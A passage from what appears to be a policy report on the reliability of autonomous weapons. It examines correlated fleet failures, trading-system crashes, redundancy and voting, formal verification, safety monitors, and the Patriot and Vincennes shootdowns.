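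Now suppose a commander can halt the whole fleet by radio. If the 800 attacks would otherwise be spread evenly over an eight-hour patrol, the fleet makes 100 an hour, and the harm depends on how quickly the commander learns of the mistake and halts the fleet.

| Time from first wrong attack to halt | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | About 5 |
| 30 minutes | About 50 |
| 1 hour | About 100 |
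| No halt possible | Up to 800 |

So a person can cut the number of wrong attacks from hundreds to a few, but only if the link works, the victims report the attacks promptly and the person decides quickly. The pace of the attacks matters as much. If the drones found all their targets in the first ten minutes, they would make 80 wrong attacks a minute, or about 240 before a halt at three minutes. Without a link, the commander could only stop launching more drones.

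An average failure rate can hide this danger. Suppose the shared fault appears in one operation in 1,000 and the drones are otherwise perfect. The average is then 0.8 wrong attacks per operation. A second fleet, whose 800 missiles each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of going wrong, has the same average. But the second fleet would make ten or more wrong attacks in fewer than one operation in 50 million, while the first would make 800 in one operation in 1,000. A military could treat the second fleet's errors as ordinary losses, but 800 wrong attacks in a single operation might start a war or cause the military to lose one.

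This argument does not depend on Perrow being right. Even a simple fault can make all 200 drones fail, whether or not they are coupled to each other, because they are copies of one design. Engineers can lower this risk, for instance by fitting different drones with different software. The case for worrying about fleet-wide failure is therefore stronger than the general case that complex systems must fail, but the risk is also easier to reduce.

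### Two failures of automated trading

Fast automation has already done great damage in financial markets before people could stop it. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, bought and sold shares uncontrollably for about 45 minutes. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share trading.

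Knight had written new software for the eight servers that sent its orders to market, and a technician failed to copy it to one of them. That server still held old code, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers had moved the function that stopped the old code when an order was complete, and nobody had retested the code afterwards. The new software reused the signal that had once switched the old code on. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, the old code on the eighth server began trading, with no working check to stop it once an order was complete.

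The system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute during the malfunction.

People were present throughout. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them because the firm had not designed them as alarms. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up but could not tell where it came from. Technicians then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too and increased the losses.

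Knight's accident looks very much like the accidents Perrow describes. Small failures occurred years apart, and the operators' remedy did harm because they misunderstood the cause. But the SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation could have averted the accident. The firm also had no clear rule for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Staff could have disconnected it without understanding the fault, so slowness alone does not explain why they failed to help.

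The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 involved many firms. According to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, written with the futures regulator, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% in minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The regulators traced the fall to a program selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, a type of share-index future, for a fund manager. A sale of that size usually took about five hours. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* relays a *New York Times* account that this one took 20 minutes because the program ignored both price and time.

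By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, according to the regulators' report, excerpted in Mother Jones (2010). Other firms' programs reacted to the falling price, and the fall sped up. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original program kept selling until 2:51, as prices recovered.

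The cause of the Flash Crash is still disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and an official at the futures regulator called the trader's conduct at least significantly responsible for the imbalance behind the crash. Whatever the cause, a simple automatic device stopped the fall by pausing trading. Nobody could have diagnosed the problem in five seconds, but the pause worked without a diagnosis. Regulators later extended the idea to individual shares, with a five-minute halt after a 10% price swing within five minutes, according to CNNMoney (2010). The Flash Crash is therefore good evidence that slack helps, but it does little to show that a person has to provide it.

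Trading accidents are an imperfect guide to war, because most weapons act far more slowly than trading programs. Knight's system made almost 1,500 trades a second, while a drone with four missiles can make four attacks and has to fly between them. A 45-minute delay was disastrous for Knight, but the hypothetical fleet above would have made about 75 of its 800 attacks in that time. Missile defences and cyber weapons are closer to trading programs, because they can act repeatedly before a person understands what is happening. The Flash Crash also required rival programs to react to each other, which weapons would do only if both sides had given theirs similar freedom to act.

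War is worse in other ways. Its accidents can kill people, whereas money lost in trading can be repaid. An exchange can halt all trading at once, but as Scharre points out, nobody can call time out in a war. Knight could watch its positions, though with some delay, whereas a commander who has lost contact with a weapon may learn nothing until somebody reports being hit.

### Is "inevitable" a useful claim?

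Perrow's critics object that calling accidents "inevitable over time" does not give a rate. Suppose one fleet averages a serious accident every 10 years and another averages one every 1,000 years. Over 20 years of service, the chance of at least one accident is about 86% for the first fleet and 2% for the second. Both would eventually have an accident if they served forever, but a defence ministry would be foolish to treat them alike. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, report that Shrivastava and colleagues made this objection, writing that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" when the wait for an accident is longer than the system's life.

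The claim is also hard to refute. If a dangerous system runs for forty years without a disaster, a supporter of Perrow can say that the disaster is still to come, or that the system was never complex enough for the theory to apply. High-reliability theory has a similar weakness, as its defence after the Gettysburg accident shows.

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by considering how organisations change over time. In their account, an organisation starts out careful, but a good record makes it complacent. Its people take shortcuts, which do no harm while there is slack. When an emergency or a special mission suddenly removes the slack, they find that they no longer understand the system well enough to run it safely. This account is more useful than either theory alone because it suggests watching for shortcuts. The people who maintain an autonomous weapon, update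 its target data and decide where to launch it can grow complacent in this way, even though the software in a stored weapon does not.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), the engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued that both schools in this debate confuse reliability with safety. In engineering, a part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system made of reliable parts can still be dangerous if the specification is wrong. A drone told to attack any vehicle with a certain radar signature might do so perfectly and destroy an ally's vehicle that has the same signature. That would be a failure of high reliability as this report uses the term, but sturdier hardware would not prevent it, because the error would have been in the requirements long before launch.

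Ding makes a similar argument from military history, and thinks that both theories start too late, with weapons already in service. In one example, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile in 1991, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. A better-drilled crew would probably not have prevented the failure.

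Ding blames the "waterfall" method of buying software, in which contractors settle the requirements first and users try the product only near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. The Aegis system on the USS Vincennes was developed this way. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at its contractor RCA, had argued for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy's crews did not get one, so they had to compare successive altitude readings themselves. In 1988 the Vincennes crew reported that a climbing Iranian airliner was descending towards them, and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

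The destroyer USS John S. McCain, which lost ten sailors when it hit an oil tanker in 2017, had touch-screen steering that confused its crew. The system's developers had not consulted the Navy's own experts on how people use equipment. Ding contrasts this with the flight-planning software the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, whose programmers had worked closely with users from the start. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the programmers took the users' advice and made several repairs within 12 hours.

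The evidence for Ding's explanation is suggestive but thin. All four main cases are American, three are accidents chosen for study, and the one success is a planning tool used in a single operation. Ding also accepts that each accident had several overlapping causes, and that the second Patriot shootdown fits Perrow's theory fairly well, because radars working close together produced false missile tracks that would have been hard to foresee. Still, Ding's explanation is more practical than Perrow's because it identifies something a defence ministry can change and because it can be tested. It would be wrong, for example, if software built with early help from users failed just as often.

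Removing people from a weapon's operation can prevent some accidents, but it also removes a safeguard. Nobody operates a fully autonomous weapon in flight, so a confusing display cannot mislead an operator into a wrong attack. But crews also find faults that designers missed and work around faults that nobody has fixed. Sailors on the USS John S. McCain regularly switched off the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. A weapon with no crew would fly with such a fault uncorrected, and its programmers might never learn of it unless the weapon recorded what happened and returned the record.

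## The case that reliability can be built in before launch

Once a fully autonomous weapon is flying, nobody can repair it or work around its faults. Supporters of the third view accept this, but they think most of the work that makes a weapon reliable can be done earlier, while engineers design and test it and commanders plan its mission. Engineers can fit spare sensors and a separate program that blocks bad decisions. Commanders can limit where the weapon goes, how long it searches and what it may attack. Supporters also doubt that having a person present is as good a safeguard as high-reliability theory suggests.

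### How well soldiers perform

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees clearly, thinks rationally and controls negative emotions. He cites studies of how real people perform. In a US Army simulation of combat, a quarter of 2,000 soldiers could not hit six targets out of ten. High anxiety cut the accuracy of experienced infantry by 20–40%. Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. Highly anxious police officers shot about one surrendering suspect in five. The US Army and Canada's defence department both examined ways to reduce such errors through training, and both doubted that the training would work in combat.

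The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives reasons why future machines might do better than people. They would have no fear or anger, could combine data from many sensors faster than a person can, and would not have to shoot first to protect themselves when a target is uncertain. They could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new information to existing expectations, which may have contributed to the Vincennes shootdown. Arkin thought it too early to tell whether the research would succeed.

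These studies are good evidence against relying on a frightened or exhausted soldier to decide when to shoot. They are weaker evidence about supervisors, because most of them tested people who were firing a gun themselves. Someone watching a drone's target data from a distant base is not under fire, and their job is to stop a bad attack. The studies are therefore not a rebuttal to Scharre's proposal to automate the shooting and keep a person as a fail-safe.

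Heller's standard is also lower than high reliability. In a later reply to critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) would allow an autonomous weapon only where it follows the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do, and would require the state that wants to use it to show this. A weapon that wrongly attacked one surrendering person in six would do better than those anxious police officers, but it would not be highly reliable. Heller thinks weapons may meet the standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps not for decades, or ever, in dense cities.

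Heller's critics object that testing a weapon in a sample of situations may not show how it will behave in new ones. Heller replies that soldiers cannot train for every situation either, and that a machine can rehearse far more of them because it does not need to eat or sleep. Training also cannot reproduce the fear of death that soldiers feel in combat, and a machine's training does not need to. This is a fair answer to anyone who trusts soldiers but demands a complete test of machines, but it does not address the risk that a whole fleet will make the same mistake at once.

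### The people around the weapon

Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics of war at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks it is a mistake to ask how reliable a weapon is without saying who is using it, where and for what. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood gives the example of a rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory, but jams more often in a swamp and more often still in a sandy desert. Yet a trained marine in the desert may get better results with it than a novice in the laboratory.

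Wood applies the same reasoning to missiles that home in on radars. These missiles generally lock on to the strongest radio source in their field of view and cannot tell military sources from civilian ones. If a crew fires one into an area with both, it may well hit the civilian source. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the crew, who should have expected it. Wood (2026) adds in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that an anti-tank weapon that searches by sound or ground vibration may mistake construction or farm machinery for a tank. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from farms and building sites.

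People therefore remain part of the system even when nobody supervises the attack. Wood estimates that a single robotic rifleman would need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist to keep it working. Larry Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, likewise argues that participants in the public debate often forget that armed forces use weapons within a larger process of planning and control. Lewis also warns that armed forces may concentrate on building a capability and neglect what they need to use it safely.

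The Navy's submarine safety programme is a high-reliability organisation, and most of its people never go to sea. That is a good reason to think a crewless weapon can have such an organisation around it. But Wood's rifle example also supports the view that people need to be present during operations. The marine gets good results partly by clearing sand out of the rifle during the operation, and nobody can do similar maintenance on a drone in flight.

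The argument also works better for simple weapons than for complex ones. Users can quickly learn that a missile homes in on the strongest radio source, but nobody can give them a similarly short rule for when an image-recognition program trained on millions of pictures will make a mistake. Wood replies that people rely on combat dogs without being able to see how they think. That is true, but handlers learn what a dog will do by working with it for a long time, and a new weapon's users may have no experience of it in war.

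Brian Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, describes how the US military tries to do this work in advance. Hall, a retired Air Force colonel, was then an autonomy analyst for the Joint Staff. The main steps are as follows:

1. The organisation that wants a weapon describes what the weapon would do by itself, and decides whether the risks are acceptable given the benefits.
2. Officials check the plan for using it against policy and law.
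3. Safety reviewers examine the design before full engineering development begins. They cover storage, transport and handling as well as use.
4. The developers commit to measurable performance thresholds. If the weapon misses a safety threshold, officials can withdraw their approval or reconsider the whole programme.
5. Testers and safety staff go on looking for hazards for as long as the weapon is in service.

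Thresholds protect people only if they measure the right things. Hall's illustrative thresholds for an autonomous weapon include passing on a target's location within two minutes and relaying data within ten seconds, but none sets a maximum rate of wrong attacks. Hall also concedes that operators find it increasingly hard to predict how such systems will perform against an enemy who adapts. In Hall's view, machines need fail-safes because they lack the common sense that people use to notice faulty data.

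The procurement failures in *Machine Failing* suggest that more paperwork before launch will not help if the requirements are wrong. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) also gives reason for caution about relying on institutions. It argues that commercial AI succeeds where institutions support it, and that war may lack this support. For example, an online shop learns within hours whether its recommendations worked, while a military gets far less feedback.

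### Limits on area, time, targets and shots

A commander can make a weapon safer, even with the same software, by giving it fewer chances to go wrong. Robert Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains how the United States has done this in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. He writes that designers give these weapons a library of approved targets, and that a weapon will not attack anything that doesn't match it. Planners also limit how large an area the weapon searches and for how long.

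The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy introduced in 1979, operated within unusually tight limits. It sat anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when its sonar detected an enemy submarine. It ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Its designers had chosen a depth where no civilian craft operated, so they did not have to make it tell civilians from soldiers.

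Land is harder. LOCAAS, an American flying munition designed to find mobile missile launchers, could search about 62 square miles. Suppose that such an area contains two civilian vehicles per square mile, and that the weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher. If it examines all 124 vehicles without finding a real target, the chance of a wrong attack is

1 − 0.999^124 ≈ 12%.

If the commander cuts the search area to 6 square miles, the weapon examines about 12 vehicles and the chance falls to about 1%. Engineers would have to make the recognition software ten times better to get the same reduction. These numbers are invented, but Pentagon leaders had the same worry. They declined to field LOCAAS after successful tests because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially with larger areas or longer searches. A radio link would have let the weapon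 receive guidance, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

Limiting the number of shots a weapon can fire reduces the damage a mistake can do, but not the chance of a mistake. Limiting how long it operates also guards against out-of-date information. Wood suggests that a commander could send a fully autonomous weapon to clear an enemy trench if it could attack only that trench and only for a short time. Wood compares this to artillery, since gunners do not make a new judgement before each shell. If friendly troops might take the trench within the hour, a weapon that shuts down after ten minutes is much safer than one that keeps searching.

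All these limits depend on someone knowing, before launch, what will be in the area. That is easier in the deep ocean, which changes slowly, than on a road. Refugees can fill a road in the time it takes a drone to reach it, and a limit on area will not protect them.

### Spare channels and voting

Engineers can also build a weapon that keeps working when some of its parts fail. A common method is to fit three separate channels, each with its own sensor and computer, and a simple device that selects the majority answer. If one channel classifies a friendly vehicle as an enemy and the other two do not, the weapon holds its fire.

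Suppose that each channel gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 uses, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two channels are wrong at the same time. Three different pairs can be wrong together, and all three can be, so the probability is

3 × (1/1,000)² × (999/1,000) + (1/1,000)³ ≈ 3 in a million.

Three mediocre channels therefore make a system more than 300 times as reliable as any one of them, but only if the channels fail independently.

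Now suppose the three channels also share a fault that makes them all give the same wrong answer once in 10,000 uses. This fault is ten times rarer than an ordinary error in one channel, but voting can't catch it because all three channels agree. It adds 100 wrong majorities per million uses to the original three.

| Design | Wrong majorities per million from independent errors | From the shared fault | Total |
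|---|---|---|---|
| Three channels | 3 | 100 | 103 |
| Five channels | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| Three channels, each ten times more reliable | 0.03 | 100 | 100 |
| Three channels, shared fault half as common | 3 | 50 | 53 |

The shared fault causes about 97% of the errors, so halving it nearly halves the total, while adding channels or improving each one makes almost no difference. An engineer should therefore look for what the channels have in common instead of adding more of them.

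Redundant sensors often share the same weaknesses. Three identical cameras, for example, all fail in the same fog. Designers can reduce this risk by combining different kinds of sensor, such as a camera, a radar and a heat detector, because fog that blinds a camera has little effect on radar. Wood thinks such combinations can greatly reduce attacks on the wrong objects. But different sensors do not help when the object itself is misleading. Russia and Ukraine have both fought with T-72 tanks, and all three sensors could correctly identify a T-72 without showing whose it was.

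Designers can also change the voting rule so that the weapon fires only when all three channels agree that the target is an enemy. Independent errors then cause a wrong attack only once in a billion uses. However, the weapon lets a real target go whenever any channel misses it, which happens about three times in 1,000. For most weapons, the reduction in wrong attacks is well worth the missed targets, though the shared fault still causes 100 wrong attacks per million uses.

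### Programs written by different people

Three copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so some engineers have proposed that separate teams write three different programs for the same job. If the teams never talk to each other, one might expect them to make different mistakes.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an imaginary missile defence system. Each student wrote a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran each one on the same million simulated cases.

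Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and on two occasions eight failed together. Independent failures would have coincided far less often, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Voting still helped. Their data imply that an average program failed about 700 times per million cases, while a majority vote among three programs picked at random failed about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. But if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once per million cases. The simple multiplication above would therefore have overstated the system's reliability by a factor of more than 30.

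Critics objected that students are not professional engineers and that a company would test its programs more thoroughly. A later NASA-sponsored experiment used 20 more carefully checked programs from four universities and also found that programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 why this happens even when the teams have no contact. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Call θ the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that two programs both fail is

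(average of θ)² + (variance of θ).

If every input is equally hard, the variance is zero and the programs fail independently. If some inputs are much harder than others, the variance can be far larger than the first term.

Suppose that 99% of the scenes a weapon encounters are easy, and each of its three channels gets one in 10,000 of them wrong. The other 1% are hard, perhaps because of smoke or damaged vehicles, and each channel gets 9% of those wrong. Each channel still fails about once in 1,000 uses overall, as before, but the majority is wrong about 230 times per million instead of three. Almost all of those errors occur in the hard scenes, which raise the error rate of every channel even if the channels have no bug in common.

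AI systems have a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Different target-recognition systems may also share training data, such as public images or a military archive, though the study covered only language models. A defence ministry that buys three recognition programs from three contractors should measure how often they fail together before it treats them as independent.

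### Proving that software is correct

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program does what its specification requires for every possible input, whereas testing covers only some inputs. A computer checks every step of the proof.

Proving software correct was for a long time too expensive for most programs. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core whose developers published their proof in 2009. It had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years, including building the tools. Engineers later put seL4 on Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned military helicopter, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Security testers who already controlled one part of the helicopter's software could not break into the parts that flew it.

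AI is greatly reducing the work needed to write such proofs. In 2025, Chenyuan Yang and colleagues described AutoVerus, a system they built that used a language model to write proofs about short programs. It succeeded on more than 90% of 150 tasks, often within 30 seconds. Models have since become far better at writing long proofs that a computer can check. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker rejects any step that does not follow. Automating the proofs removes one of the main practical objections to verifying all of a weapon's control software.

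Formal verification still needs a correct specification. An engineer can specify that a weapon must never fire outside certain coordinates, after a certain time, or more than four times, and can then prove that the software enforces those limits. Nobody has defined as precisely what an enemy tank looks like in every light, from every angle and under any camouflage, so there is nothing to prove the recognition software against. Verification can therefore make a weapon's limits very dependable, but its choice of target within them remains uncertain.

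### A simple monitor over a complex controller

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed letting a complex program run a machine while a much simpler one stands by. A monitor switches control to the simple program if the complex one is about to take the machine outside safe conditions. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor and the simple program work and that the switch comes early enough, but not that the complex program is correct.

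The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a device that works on a similar principle, although this one overrides a pilot. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the device rolls it upright and pulls it into a climb. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots since 2014, some of whom had lost consciousness.

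On a weapon, a monitor could sit between the program that picks targets and the circuit that fires. Before each attack, it would check whether the weapon is inside its permitted area, whether its time has run out, how many shots it has taken, and whether its sensors agree. If any check failed, the monitor would keep the weapon from firing. The monitor could be small enough for engineers to verify completely, and it would work even if the targeting program was badly wrong.

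Even these simple checks depend on good data. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, a weapon has to estimate its position from its own movements, and a good aircraft system's estimate drifts by roughly a mile an hour. A careful designer would make the monitor shrink the permitted area to allow for the drift. After an hour, an 8-by-8-mile square would shrink to 6 by 6, so the weapon could attack in only 36 of its original 64 square miles.

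The harder problem is that a monitor must detect the failure it is meant to prevent. The F-16's device can do this because it can measure the height, speed and direction that determine whether the plane will hit the ground. Whether an attack is wrong depends on what the target is, so a monitor would have to identify targets better than the main program does, or at least fail on different ones. If engineers could build such a monitor, they would probably want to use it as the main program.

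A monitor can prevent some mistaken attacks. It can block an attack if the weapon's program classified the supposed tank as a bus a second earlier, or if the target is moving faster than any tank can. It can also measure how much a scene differs from those in the training data and block attacks when the difference is too large. But Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that many such measures are unreliable. A program trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat, because it has learned only which features distinguish the two animals. A weapon trained to tell tanks from trucks could just as confidently label a combine harvester a tank. For this reason, a monitor that relies only on the main program's confidence is much weaker than one with its own sensor.

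### What holding fire costs

When a monitor finds a problem, a weapon can usually reach a safe state easily by not firing, whereas an airliner cannot stop in mid-air. Arkin's point about self-protection also applies. A soldier who hesitates may die, but a drone can wait, move closer and look again, and at worst the enemy destroys a machine.

Designers can also make weapons become safe in ways that a malfunction is unlikely to prevent. Under the 1996 international landmine rules, at least 90% of the mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days. As a backup, the mines must also go dead when a component such as a battery runs out, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup must work on 99 of every 100 mines that fail to destroy themselves. A battery will run flat whether or not the software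 is working, so it is a better fail-safe than another program would be.

A monitor that makes weapons hold fire will also block some correct attacks, and a stricter monitor will block more of them. Suppose a fleet's target-picking software proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 10 are wrong. A relaxed monitor might catch nine of the wrong attacks and block 5% of the correct ones, or about 50. To catch 99% of wrong attacks, it might have to block 30% of the correct ones, or about 300. These figures are invented, but any monitor that works from imperfect data involves this kind of trade-off. If each blocked attack means that a drone runs out of fuel and crashes, the military could lose about 250 more drones under the stricter setting to prevent about one more wrong attack.

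A commander who is losing a war may not accept that drawback. The easiest remedy would be to relax the monitor by changing one setting, which can undo years of design work. The review process that Hall describes could forbid this change until the weapon has been tested again, much as the submarine safety programme forbids a submarine from sailing without the right paperwork. But the Navy adopted that rule in peacetime and has never had to choose between keeping it and losing a major war.

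Holding fire may not be safe for a defensive weapon. If a ship's missile defence stops because its sensors give conflicting readings, the incoming missile may kill the crew. The designer has to weigh the risk of firing at the wrong target against the risk of failing to fire at a real threat, and can make both errors rare only if the system recognises targets very accurately. The case for building in reliability is therefore much stronger for a drone searching an empty stretch of sea, which can abandon the search with only the drone lost, than for a weapon that has to fire within seconds to save the people it protects.

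## Whether people on the spot prevent failures or cause them

Missile defences, which have to fire within seconds, also provide the best evidence about human supervisors, because armies and navies have run them with people at the controls for decades and official inquiries have examined the worst mistakes. Assessing each accident means working out what the machine did, what the people did, and what would probably have happened without the people, though the last is always partly a guess.

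### Two shootdowns by Patriot batteries

In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft also fly.

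Patriot batteries fired at 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq: nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. *Machine Failing* gives a total of 12, apparently because it includes an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired at the battery.

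The first friendly aircraft was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's flight path fitted the computer's criteria for such missiles. Those criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder also did not answer the electronic challenge that identifies friendly aircraft. It had failed, probably through a loss of power, without the airmen knowing.

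The battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming at them and had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They also had not loaded the codes for a second identification check. They fired and killed both airmen.

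American and British investigators emphasised different causes. US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the crew's training. It thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

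A Patriot in automatic mode with nobody at the controls would almost certainly have fired too, since it would have applied the same criteria to the same data. The crew failed to stop an error they had not caused. Their presence may have made waiting harder, because they were firing in self-defence. An army could order an uncrewed battery to wait and risk losing its radar, although that might leave the troops the battery protects without a defence.

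After the first shootdown, the batteries kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before any shot, but they left the system in automatic mode. About a week later, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. Hawley recounts that the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But because the system was in automatic mode, one launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and detected a US Navy F/A-18. It shot the aircraft down, killing the pilot.

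So the director had ordered the batteries to fire without meaning to, having either forgotten or never known that they were in automatic mode. The *Washington Post* reported in December 2004, in an article preserved in the AI Incident Database, that a military investigation traced the shootdown to operators at two batteries. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight.

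Without people, a Patriot in automatic mode with its launchers ready would have fired at the false track even sooner. The rule that people had set to keep the launchers on standby prevented this until someone mistakenly lifted it.

### What the Patriot figures can and cannot show

The two accidents may show that operators are a poor check on a machine, since they accepted a wrong identification in the first and released the weapon by accident in the second. They may also show that people can prevent further accidents. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and none fired again during the invasion.

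The second reading is weaker than it sounds. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so the ban was never tested. Senior commanders imposed it after the second accident, not operators who had noticed a fault. Commanders could ground a fleet of fully autonomous weapons in the same way, but could not recall those already out of contact.

*Machine Failing* reports that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them, yet the batteries fired at only two. The crews, the rules or the software may have stopped the other mistakes from becoming attacks. Any false identifications that crews rejected would be evidence in their favour, but without a count of them, nobody can say how good a check the crews were.

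The number of friendly aircraft matters too. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while about 60 Patriot batteries were scanning the sky, so the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Two wrong shots in two million observations would be one in a million, the rate the invented air defence weapon at the start needed to reach. But two of the 11 shots, or 18%, were at friendly aircraft. Both figures can be right because real targets were rare. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two errors would have been about 0.2% of the shots. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* makes the related point that automating the defence would have made more sense under heavy missile attack.

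All nine genuine targets were ballistic missiles. The only object that a Patriot shot down as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A crew that knew an anti-radiation missile warning was unlikely to be correct would have had good reason to wait, even with no new information on the screen.

### The Vincennes

In the Patriot accidents, the machine misidentified the target. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 after its crew misread accurate radar data. The ship was in a gunfight with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's Aegis system could track an aircraft but could not tell what type it was, so the crew had to judge that themselves.

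The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes several mistakes. An operator left the identification equipment pointed at the airfield, where it may have picked up a military aircraft's signal, and announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the label. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, adds that a sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule and missed it, partly because the room was dark and the airports were in different time zones.

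The crew then told the captain that the aircraft was descending. The official investigation could not explain this, but Cox attributes it to a change of track numbers. The computer had given the airliner a new number and assigned its old one, 4474, to an American jet descending towards a carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew described the jet instead of the airliner. *Machine Failing* treats this as only one possible explanation; another is that someone mistook the aircraft's decreasing distance for its altitude. It also reports that later studies cast doubt on the popular theory that the crew saw what they expected to see, and instead attributed the error to too much information and awkward displays.

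Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired even without the altitude error. The captain had less than five minutes to act after learning of the aircraft, which was flying towards the ship and did not answer warnings. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. But Crowe was also defending the Navy's conduct, and had wrongly told reporters that the ship was in international waters.

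The frigate USS Sides provides a better comparison. Its captain, David Carlson, was told that the aircraft was an F-14, but saw that it was climbing and not emitting a fighter's radar signals. He had the ship's missile radar pointed at it, which would probably have alarmed a military pilot, and got no reaction. He correctly concluded that it was an airliner, but did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its technology gave its crew better information.

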